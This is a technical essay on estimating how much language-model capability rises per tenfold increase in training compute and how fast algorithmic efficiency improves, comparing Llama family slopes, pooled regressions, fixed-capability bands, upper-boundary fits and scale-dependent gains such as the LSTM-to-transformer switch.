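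Fitting a shared slope to the eleven Llama models, with compute as the only input, gives 10.9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 14.3. Giving each family its own slope hardly improves the fit. If the true slopes were identical, chance would produce at least as large an improvement more than half the time. The data therefore don't establish that Llama 3.1 has a lower slope than the other two families, yet that difference is why the efficiency gain in the paper's table rises from 4x to 20x.

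If each year frontier scores rise by 13 ECI points (0.55 on the original scale) and compute grows fivefold, the shared slope also gives a central estimate of about 3x a year for the efficiency gain. The interval around the slope corresponds to gains from under 2x to about 10x. This range still assumes that a slope measured on weak models from 2023 and 2024 holds at the frontier.

### Small models trained on a lot of data

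Models in a family share a recipe but differ in more than compute. A developer can raise training compute by enlarging the network, adding data, or both, and Meta mostly enlarged the network. Epoch AI's compute figures imply that every Llama 2 model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or some 290 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 29 for the largest. The ratio of tokens to parameters varies far more in Llama 3.1. All three sizes used the same 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 1,950 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and 39 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

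Meta had a practical reason to train its small models on a lot of text, since small models are cheap to run. But because the body of text is fixed, the slope measures only the return to a larger network. A laboratory planning its next frontier model would normally increase both the size of the network and the amount of text.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ran into this problem when they plotted METR's time horizon against compute for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The two families had similar slopes, but the lines levelled off at the top. To correct for the uneven use of data, they turned to the Chinchilla formula, a 2022 fit of a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to its parameters N and training tokens D:

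loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters are constants. The formula gives an expected loss for each model's actual N and D. Whitfill and colleagues then calculated the least compute that could reach that loss with the best balance of parameters and data, and used that figure in place of the model's actual compute. This raised the R² of the fit with a single shared slope from 0.906 to 0.949. Some of the levelling-off remained, and they don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

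For Llama 3.1, this correction makes the line flatter as well as straighter. The 8-billion-parameter model is furthest from the best balance of parameters and data, so its adjusted compute falls the most. The family then spans a wider range of compute with the same scores. A developer who scaled parameters and data together would gain less per tenfold increase in compute than the raw Llama 3.1 slope suggests. The lopsided use of data therefore can't explain why that slope is low.

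### The flat slope of Llama 3.1

Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has a lower k than its predecessors. Distillation of the smaller models would explain it, because distilled models would score well for their recorded compute, but as far as the researchers know, Meta didn't do that. They are more suspicious of this estimate than of the others, but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the average k would be 0.19 and the efficiency gain would be 4x to 5x a year.

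In Epoch AI's figures, Llama 3.1's slope flattens only between the two largest models. The family gains 12.2 points per tenfold increase in compute from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same as LLaMA, but only 5.2 from 70 billion to 405 billion.

This comparison depends heavily on the smallest model. Its score is 115.5, with a plausible range of 104.6 to 121.0. The family's slope would be 16.6 points per tenfold increase in compute if the true score were at the bottom of that range, and 5.4 if it were at the top. The model's compute is also uncertain, since Epoch AI records 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP but an estimate from parameter and token counts gives about 7.5 × 10²³. Using estimates from these counts for all three models lowers the slope from 9.1 to 8.1.

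Other families in the same table suggest that Llama 3.1 may not be an exception. The slopes below are least-squares fits to Epoch AI's figures, ordered by each family's highest score.

| Family (developer) | Sizes used | ECI scores | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT (MosaicML) | 2 | 93 to 100 | 9.9 |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2 | 94 to 104 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 4 | 96 to 109 | 12.2 |
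| Gemma (Google DeepMind) | 2 | 94 to 111 | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 4 | 98 to 113 | 12.8 |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 3 | 117 to 121 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind) | 2 | 120 to 122 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2 | 116 to 123 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 3 | 116 to 129 | 9.1 |

A single slope estimated from two models is not very reliable. But the five weaker families all have steeper slopes than the four stronger ones, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

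There are at least three possible explanations. The index may stretch the low end of the scale, which would make the steep slopes partly an artefact of its units. Compute may really add less capability at higher levels. Or developers may have improved the training of their small models through distillation or data written by other models, as with the Phi models, which trained partly on machine-generated text. The compute figures miss such improvements, so the flat slopes would then understate what compute alone can do.

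The first two explanations imply that a forecaster should use the slopes of the stronger families, because the frontier is well above all of them. On the same assumptions as before (13 points a year at the frontier and fivefold growth in compute), a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute implies an efficiency gain of about 2.5x a year, while a slope of 6.5 implies about 20x.

Models with the same brand name aren't always built the same way. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 133.1 and Llama 4 Scout 130.6, although Maverick took about half as much training compute. Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total and Scout 109 billion, but both use 17 billion on each token. Fitting a line to these two models would give a negative k, which would reflect their difference in design more than the effect of compute.

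### Newer families

The obvious way to improve the estimate is to add more recent families. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the capability data needed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested about 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families, on the same six benchmarks and with the same procedure. This avoids one source of error in Epoch AI's scores, some of which come from outside tests with different set-ups.

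Zhang and colleagues' results also bear on which version of a model to use. The main training run produces a base model, which developers and outside users then tune further in post-training. Zhang and colleagues often found that base models trained with more compute scored below those trained with less. Scores rose much more steadily with compute among the best post-trained models, which they defined by the 98th percentile of scores at each level of base-model compute.

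The gap between base and post-trained models was small on tests of knowledge but large on mathematics and instruction following. The slope estimated for a family can therefore be wrong if only some sizes were post-trained. This may have happened with Llama 2 in Epoch AI's table, which includes a chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model but only base versions of the smaller ones. If tuning raised the largest model's score, it also made the slope too steep.

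For 2026 releases, compute figures are harder to find than scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January, has both a score and a compute estimate in the table, but one model isn't enough to estimate a slope. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, has a compute estimate but no score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has scores of 156, 149 and 146 for its standard, mini and nano versions, but no compute figures. If OpenAI published compute figures for all three, they would give a slope far closer to the frontier than any Llama family can, provided that OpenAI didn't distil the two smaller models from the largest.

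## Estimating the slope from the whole historical record

An estimate of k from one model family depends on a handful of models, most of them weak by current standards. Pooling models across developers and years lets analysts use every model with both a capability score and a compute figure, including frontier systems such as GPT-4 and Grok 4. Ho and colleagues fitted one line to all such models in their data and got a k of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). That interval is narrower than the gap between the slopes of Llama 3.1 and Llama 2.

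However, the interval only reflects the scatter around the line, so it can be narrow even if the slope is wrong. Later models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the pooled slope includes some of the effect of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their estimate of 0.22 too high.

### How better algorithms steepen the line

In a pooled sample, the equation C = k ln F + b has a different b for each model. Putting this into the earlier formula for a least-squares slope gives

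pooled slope = k + Cov(b, ln F) / Var(ln F)

Within a family, b is constant, so the second term is zero. Across the whole record, the term is positive if models with more compute tend to have better algorithms.

The bias is largest when compute and algorithms rise in lockstep. Suppose the record has one frontier model a year, each with five times the compute of the last and a b that is 0.297 higher. Then ln F rises by 1.609 a year, and the second term is 0.297 / 1.609, or 0.185. If the true k is 0.168, the fitted slope is 0.35. At that slope, the rise in compute accounts for 0.57 points a year, which is all of the growth in the score. The fit would therefore attribute about twice as much growth to compute as compute caused, and none to algorithms.

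The mistake wouldn't show in the fit, because the points would lie exactly on the line, and adding more years of the same pattern wouldn't help. Statisticians call this collinearity, meaning that two explanatory variables move together so closely that the data can't separate their effects.

The actual record is less extreme because developers release small models every year as well as large ones. If b is unrelated to compute among models of the same date, the bias becomes

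bias = (yearly growth of b / yearly growth of ln F) × R²

where R² is the share of the variance in ln F that release dates account for. Take models spread evenly over three years, with compute growing fivefold a year. The trend contributes a variance of 1.609² × 0.75, or 1.94. If ln F also has a standard deviation of 2 among models of the same date, that adds another 4. R² is then 1.94 / 5.94, or 0.33, and the bias is 0.06. A true k of 0.168 would come out as 0.23.

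This is close to the 0.22 that Ho and colleagues found. The match shows that the bias could plausibly account for the whole gap between the pooled slope and the family average, though it doesn't prove that 0.168 is right, because the spread of 2 is only an illustration. Setting k to 0.22 lowers the implied rate of research progress, measured as the efficiency gain among models at the frontier of capability, from about 6x a year to 2.7x, with an interval from 1.1x to 6.5x.

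The true slope could be higher than 0.22, so that figure is only a rough upper limit. Errors in the compute figures flatten a pooled line just as they flatten a line fitted to a single family. The covariance among models of the same date can also be negative. For example, a small model distilled from a large one has a high b for its recorded compute, and enough such models would lower the slope.

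### Adding the release date

An obvious remedy is to include time in the equation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this in 2024 by adding two time terms to the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss:

loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−dt)

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and d set how fast better algorithms shrink the two sources of error. A year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by exp(a/α) and the data by exp(d/β). Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the yearly efficiency gain is exp(a/α + d/β). As in exp(Δb / k), progress over time is divided by the return to scale, so an error in the return to scale again causes an error in the estimate of progress.

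The paper fitted this law to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. It compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well they predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. The preferred version drops E, which the data could not determine, and gives each text collection its own A and B. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). This estimate covers only the main training run, so it excludes gains from techniques applied afterwards, such as training a model to reason.

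The time terms didn't fully solve the problem. The preferred version had an R² of about 0.91 on models held out of the fit. Versions in which progress changed the exponents did nearly as well, at 0.88 to 0.91, so the data barely distinguish algorithms that save a fixed share of compute from ones that change the return to compute. When the researchers excluded transformers (the network design behind modern language models), 127 models remained. The central estimate of the halving time was still close, at 8.8 months, but its interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

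The paper lists as a limitation that scaling and new algorithms arrived at the same time. It also notes that extrapolating its rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total saving of 22,000x, although no pair of models in its data shows a saving even half that large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a rate of 2.1x a year over roughly the same years and a total saving of 3,360x. It argues that a trend over time may be a trend in compute, because training runs grew so regularly that the two are hard to tell apart.

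Ho and colleagues tried the simplest version of the remedy on their capability scores:

C = k ln F + h × (years since the first model) + constant

Here h is the yearly growth of b. They found an h of 0.37 (interval 0.29 to 0.46) and an efficiency gain of about 20x a year (interval 7x to 40x). Since the gain equals exp(h / k), k must be about 0.37 / ln 20, or 0.12. Adding a single variable cut the pooled slope almost in half.

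| Method, all from Ho and colleagues | k | Growth of b per year | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| All models, no date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) |
| All models, with date | 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 | 20x (7x to 40x) |

We can safely conclude that the true k lies between 0.12 and 0.22, where the family average falls, only if the regression that includes the date is biased downward, which is likely but not certain. That regression estimates k entirely from comparisons between models of similar age, so its estimate is too low if the smaller models have better recipes for their size and too high if the larger ones do.

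Errors in the compute estimates also shrink the slope more in this version, because including the date removes some of the true variation in compute but none of the error. In the three-year example, an error of 1.4 in ln F (Epoch AI's "Likely" grade) would shrink the slope by about a quarter without the date and by a third with it.

Including the date multiplies the standard error of k by 1 / √(1 − R²), where R² is again the share of variance in ln F due to dates. At an R² of 0.33, the standard error rises by about a fifth. In a sample of only frontier models, R² might be 0.95, and the standard error would be 4.5 times as large as without the date. An analyst therefore needs many models from below the frontier, but these are the ones most likely to have been distilled or trained on machine-generated data.

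### Separating developers as well as dates

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, went further and gave each major developer its own starting level. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. They regressed the log-odds of a model's score on its log compute, its release period (one of three) and its developer. Ten large developers have separate terms, and the rest fall into three groups by the average size of their models.

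Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50% to 69%. This can't be compared directly with k, because the log-odds on one benchmark also depend on how sharply that benchmark separates models. The implied efficiency gain is easier to compare. Reaching the same score took 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last, and the midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5x a year. This counts only progress shared across the field, not what individual developers kept to themselves.

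The developer terms remove a bias that the date can't. If one company always has better methods and trains larger models, a regression without these terms attributes the benefit of its methods to compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Microsoft's figure is probably so high in large part because its Phi models were trained on machine-generated text. The study calculates compute from each model's own parameters and tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to produce that text.

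The estimate holds each developer's advantage constant over the whole two and a half years, which seems doubtful. A company that improved its methods faster than the field while also scaling up would still make compute look too productive. Date and developer also leave a lot of the variation in efficiency unexplained. Among models from the ten large developers, those at the 90th percentile of unexplained efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5 the ratio was 186. If even a small part of this variation is related to model size, it will bias the slope.

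The study's best-known conclusion, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, should be treated with particular caution. The study compares Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model in the last, and puts the increase in compute at nearly 5,000x. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual count, which would put GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10²⁷. That is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size or the amount of data it used. In the regression, GPT-4.5 also appears unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which is what an overestimate of its compute would produce.

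### Comparing models at a fixed capability

Another way to measure efficiency is to hold capability fixed, as Ho and colleagues did with their capability bands. They fitted a line to the successive low-compute records in each band that had at least three.

The resulting rates are unstable, running from 2x to 400x a year with a median of 10x. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives a yearly gain of 300x, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10x, even though the two share two-thirds of their range. The real yearly gain can't differ by a factor of 30 between them, so the difference must come from which models happen to fall inside each band.

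Short gaps between releases can also distort the estimate. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 made a fivefold saving over Grok 4, which was only a month older, and that a careless analyst could annualize this into a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

The same exercise gives higher rates on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the least compute used to reach a given index score fell by 16x a year at the median threshold. A weighted average of the logarithms gives a rate of nearly 60x a year. The results are again erratic, ranging from 2x to almost 30,000x across thresholds.

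Inefficient starting models explain only a small part of these figures. xAI with Grok 3 and Meta with Llama 3.1 405B arguably used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later developers could match those models with less compute and without any new discovery. Leaving out both models lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x.

Missing data may matter more. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less compute, but it can't serve as the starting point without a good compute estimate. Some of the later models' scores may also come from tuning for the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Reasoning can fairly be called an algorithmic advance, like the transformer, but the extra compute used for each answer offsets part of the training compute it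 saves.

The method is also biased towards fast progress, because it picks the model with the lowest recorded compute. If ten equally good models were trained with equal compute, and each had an independent error of 0.67 in its estimated ln F (Epoch AI's "Confident" grade), the lowest of the ten estimates would on average be 1.54 standard errors too low. That model would therefore seem to have needed 2.8 times less compute than it did. As developers release more models, the apparent record keeps falling even if training becomes no more efficient.

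Data from Mertens and colleagues suggest that the choice of models can matter a lot. They set a low threshold on MMLU-Pro, 15% after correcting for guessing, which a model had already passed in January 2023. Among the ten large developers, the least compute needed to pass it fell 50-fold over the period they studied. Including small developers raised this to nearly 8,000-fold. The gain shared across developers in their regression was only 7.5-fold. Part of the difference is real, since some developers have better methods. But a small developer's model with an exceptional score is also more likely than most to be distilled, tuned to the test or wrongly recorded.

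Even a correct rate of this kind measures how quickly followers catch up. Followers can train on a leader's outputs and know in advance that the goal is achievable, so the rate is less useful for predicting what a leading developer would gain from more compute. It is useful for predicting how fast a capability will spread, and an estimate for that purpose should include distilled models.

Fixed comparisons can still yield an estimate of k if one also holds compute fixed and measures the rise in capability. Ho and colleagues did this for models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference level. The best scores rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The efficiency gain equals exp(Δb / k), so dividing 0.4 by ln 10 gives a k of about 0.17, nearly the same as the average from the Llama families.

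The agreement is weak evidence. With a gain of 5x a year instead of 10x, k would be 0.25, and with 20x it would be 0.13, both well within the spread of the bands. The two medians also come from different groups of models. A further check gives a conflicting result. If algorithms add 0.4 units a year and frontier scores rise by 0.55, compute contributes only 0.15. Dividing that by 1.609 gives a k of 0.09, about half the first answer. A likely reason is that both medians describe the most efficient models, while the 0.55 describes the most capable ones.

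### Fitting the upper boundary

A pooled line runs through the middle of the data, and poorly trained models pull it down. Someone planning a training run cares more about what a competent developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimated this upper boundary as the 98th percentile of post-trained scores, using about 5,000 models from existing leaderboards in addition to the ones they tested themselves.

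They fitted an S-shaped curve in log compute with an asymmetric penalty. A model above the curve counts 49 times as much as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. They did not use the single best score because it tends to rise as more people release models, even if methods stay the same, and because one freak result can distort it. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

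The main advantage of this design is that it can be tested on later models. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each lasting three months, up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to the models in one period and calculated the share of models in the next that lay above it, within the range of compute that both periods covered. If the boundary hasn't moved, that share should still be about 2%.

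It stayed within two percentage points of that target on four benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (a science test) and MUSR (a test of multi-step reasoning). On MATH Level 5, too many later models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. The same shift was milder on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

A boundary set far too high would pass this test, because a boundary that no later model exceeds misses the target by just two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the fitting penalty on later models. Averaged over all six benchmarks, this penalty was about a fifth lower for the S-shaped curve than for a flat boundary that doesn't use compute, so compute clearly helps to predict the best scores.

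The periods are also short. At an efficiency gain of 6x a year, three months of progress would equal only a 1.6x increase in compute, which could easily go unnoticed. Many models in later periods were also new versions of old base models, which better methods for the main training run can't improve because that run is already over. Llama 3 8B, for example, was the base for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last.

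The newly tested models, which include releases up to March 2026, provide a longer and more convincing check. On most benchmarks, the old boundary still lay above nearly all of them. The exception was again MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mainly at high compute. This suggests that k may have changed, since a rise in b would have lifted the curve at low compute too.

The stable boundary on MMLU-Pro need not conflict with the 7.5x gain that Mertens and colleagues found on the same benchmark, because the two results cover different periods and measure different things. If ordinary developers adopt methods that the best developers already use, the average rises while the boundary stays where it is. The stability also depends on having compute on the horizontal axis. When Zhang and colleagues used parameter counts instead, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Pro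 rose from 15% to 52% between the start and end of their data. Some of that rise presumably came from training small models on more text, which adds compute, rather than from better algorithms.

Upper boundaries work less well for frontier models, for which compute figures are scarce. Using Epoch AI's data, Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. The sample mixes older models with newer ones trained to reason, which can score higher with less training compute, so these results don't show that compute is useless for mathematics.

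### Recognising a bad estimate

Each design has a typical way of going wrong that an analyst can look for before trusting its slope:

| Design | What speaks for it | How it fails | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models | It uses all the data and includes the frontier | Better algorithms in later models steepen the line | Later models lie above the line at the same compute, and k drops when the date is added |
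| Regression with date terms | It removes steady progress shared by the whole field | Date and compute are too closely linked | Dropping a few models moves k and the growth of b in opposite directions, while their combined growth hardly changes |
| Date and developer terms | It also removes lasting differences between developers | A developer's methods improve faster than the field's | One developer's later models all lie above the prediction, and its earlier ones below |
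| Fixed capability | It needs no scaling equation or equal units | Unusual models set the start or end of the trend | Rates jump when the band moves slightly or one model is left out |
| Upper boundary | It ignores poorly trained models and can be tested on later ones | New methods raise the best attainable score | Too many later models exceed the boundary |

A design can pass its check and still overstate the slope, k. This happens if developers train larger models whenever their algorithms are good, because compute and algorithm quality are then correlated even among models of the same date and developer.

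## When algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training

The formula exp(Δb / k) gives a single efficiency gain for a year of research, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. In the equation C = k ln F + b, such an algorithm raises b and leaves k unchanged, so the old and new methods are parallel lines on a graph of capability against log compute. If the assumption holds, a researcher could measure the saving on a model small enough to train on one chip and expect the same saving for GPT-5.

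A scale-dependent improvement is one whose efficiency gain changes with the amount of training compute. The simplest kind steepens the line. Suppose that a new algorithm does as well as the old one at some level of compute, F₀, and that above F₀ its slope is 1.25k instead of k. A developer who uses it at compute F gains 1.25k ln(F / F₀) over the crossover point. With the old algorithm, the same gain takes a larger amount of compute, F*, for which k ln(F* / F₀) = 1.25k ln(F / F₀). The saving is therefore

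F* / F = (F / F₀)^0.25

which comes to 3.2x at a hundred times F₀ and 10x at ten thousand times F₀.

If compute grows fivefold a year and research stops, the saving still grows by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5, every year. Anyone who measures algorithmic progress against the old method will find about 50% a year, even if the laboratory has invented nothing since the switch. The fixed-k procedure makes the same error because it counts the gain from the steeper slope as part of b. With k at 0.168, the steeper slope is 0.21, and the difference adds 0.068 to b each year. That would be nearly a quarter of the 0.297 yearly rise that Ho and colleagues found at the frontier.

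A steeper slope also looks the same as faster growth in compute. In the example, fivefold growth in compute on the new line raises capability as fast as 7.5-fold growth on the old one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how models trained with little compute might catch up with the frontier, uses this equivalence to argue that scale-dependent progress would not change its results. Treating the two as equivalent is safe while compute keeps growing steadily, but if compute stops growing, the extra progress from the steeper slope stops too.

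### Tracing the gains to particular algorithms

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first version November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption. They started from the 2024 estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the inventions that accounted for this gain.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, which remove one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, such as a different optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) or a different way of marking word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the savings from the modern components were small. Multiplying the savings from separate tests of four components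 gave 3.43x, but a "Retro" transformer with all four old parts needed only 1.33x as much compute as the modern one. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Estimates that multiply the gains from separate ablations are therefore likely to be too high.

The ablations accounted for less than 10x of the 22,000x, and the researchers' survey of other papers added less than another 10x, so they tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Transformers replaced LSTMs from 2017 on. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach the better loss of 4.4.

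In a later revision of the paper, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. On logarithmic axes, the modern transformer's line is about 1.4 times as steep as the LSTM's and almost parallel to the Retro version's. Even the small difference in slope between the modern and Retro versions would double the modern transformer's advantage between 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOP.

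The other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two rules by entering them into the Chinchilla formula for loss, without running an experiment. They calculated that the correction saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2x at 10²⁰ and nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³. The lines for the two rules don't have a constant ratio of slopes, so scale dependence need not take the simple form of the example above.

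| Change | Evidence | Compute saved | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (using the 2020 rule) | Scaling runs, extrapolated | 846x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | Formula | Nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each token) | Earlier papers | About 2x | Assumed not |
| Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | Ablation and scaling runs | 1.87x | Hardly |
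| Rescaling signals before each block instead of after it | Ablation | 1.87x | Hardly |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Ablation | 1.44x | Hardly |
| SwiGLU activation function | Ablation | 1.17x | Hardly |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Ablation | Under 1.05x | Hardly |

Together, the changes up to 2025 give a saving of 21,400x over an LSTM, after an adjustment for overlapping components. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the logarithm of that saving (savings multiply, so their logarithms add). For 2012 to 2023, the total is 6,930x, including a factor of 2,700x that depends on scale. The later revision halves the total to 3,360x. In the first version, the changes that don't depend on scale give about 2.6x over eleven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this to 0.09 a year in natural logarithms, or about 9%, and notes that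 it is far below other measures. The 2024 estimate is 0.99 in the same units.

The "2025 frontier" in these calculations is only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues took this figure from a trend through notable models. At GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, their equation would give about 60x for the Chinchilla correction alone.

### The same models at 63% a year and at zero

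If savings depend on scale, a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, each trained by the same method but with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers, which use the whole network on every token, stays at 2x.

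The two rates measure different things, so neither is wrong. The first measures how much compute the transformer has saved so far. A laboratory that already uses transformers gets none of that 63% on top of what its own scaling curve predicts.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares the 21,400x saving with the saving when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, the saving from 2017 to 2025 is only 155x, and efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155x comes from the switch to transformers, so efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP has improved much more slowly since then.

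Scale dependence seems to do limited harm to the estimates of k from model families. The Llama models are all transformers from after the Chinchilla study, so neither of the two large changes separates one Llama family from another. A single k may be a tolerable approximation within that group, but it is a poor one for the 2024 estimate, whose data include both LSTMs and transformers. Scale dependence also can't explain why stronger families in Epoch AI's table have flatter slopes than weaker ones, since scale-dependent improvements would make the stronger families' slopes steeper.

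### A millionfold extrapolation

The experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and, at 40 tokens per parameter, used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 846x figure applies to a run with a million times as much compute, and GPT-4 used a hundred million times as much. The final experiments ran for three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

Small changes in the fitted slopes therefore change the estimated total gain a lot. When the revised paper varies the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain across that range, so the conclusion about their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

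The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, a technique that disables random connections during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Tuning other settings might help as much at larger sizes and narrow the gap. Their transformer results are easier to trust, because an independent study with the same tokenizer and slightly different data found similar exponents.

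These experiments may also have understated the difference. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes the transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, but the models in these experiments processed only 128 tokens at a time.

The earlier experiments that Gundlach and colleagues review give mixed results on whether a model's design affects scaling. A 2017 study found the same scaling exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 study found little difference between several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and transformer. But a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper slope for transformers.

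### Which kind of improvement is typical

A defender of the single k can reply that most algorithms that work keep working as models grow. Evidence on optimizers supports this. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents between 0.049 and 0.051 for several optimizers in an earlier study, where the better optimizers shifted the whole curve without changing its slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* likewise says that improvements to the constant are more common than improvements to the exponent. It tests transformer changes that do improve the exponent, but the largest saving is a modest 1.55x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

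This reply is probably right about the number of improvements but wrong about their combined size. A dozen algorithms that each reduce the compute needed by 1.2x at every scale give a total saving of about 9x. A single algorithm whose savings grow with scale can exceed that if compute grows far enough, as the transformer seems to have done.

The saving from mixture of experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2x, but Forethought points to two studies in which it grows with compute, one finding 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. The studies differ considerably on the amount, but if they are right that the saving grows, progress measured against ordinary transformers isn't zero, and scale-dependent changes make up more than 91% of the total.

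Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the main finding and draws a stronger conclusion from it. He says he is no expert on the subject, but he thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, other than the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, have improved compute efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year.

He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some methods make it practical to process long texts, but he can't say how much they are worth. Engineering for particular chips saves money, but the gains are limited because no chip can run faster than its peak speed. Better data and training methods, such as those behind reasoning models, also matter, but he doesn't think a single efficiency figure captures the effect of those training methods.

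Byrnes uses these categories to question an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a larger cluster cuts utilisation from 60% to 40% and engineers bring it back to 60%, a company may call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, even though its compute growth already includes those operations. Byrnes is guessing about how Amodei counts, but the distinction is useful for anyone who measures F in operations.

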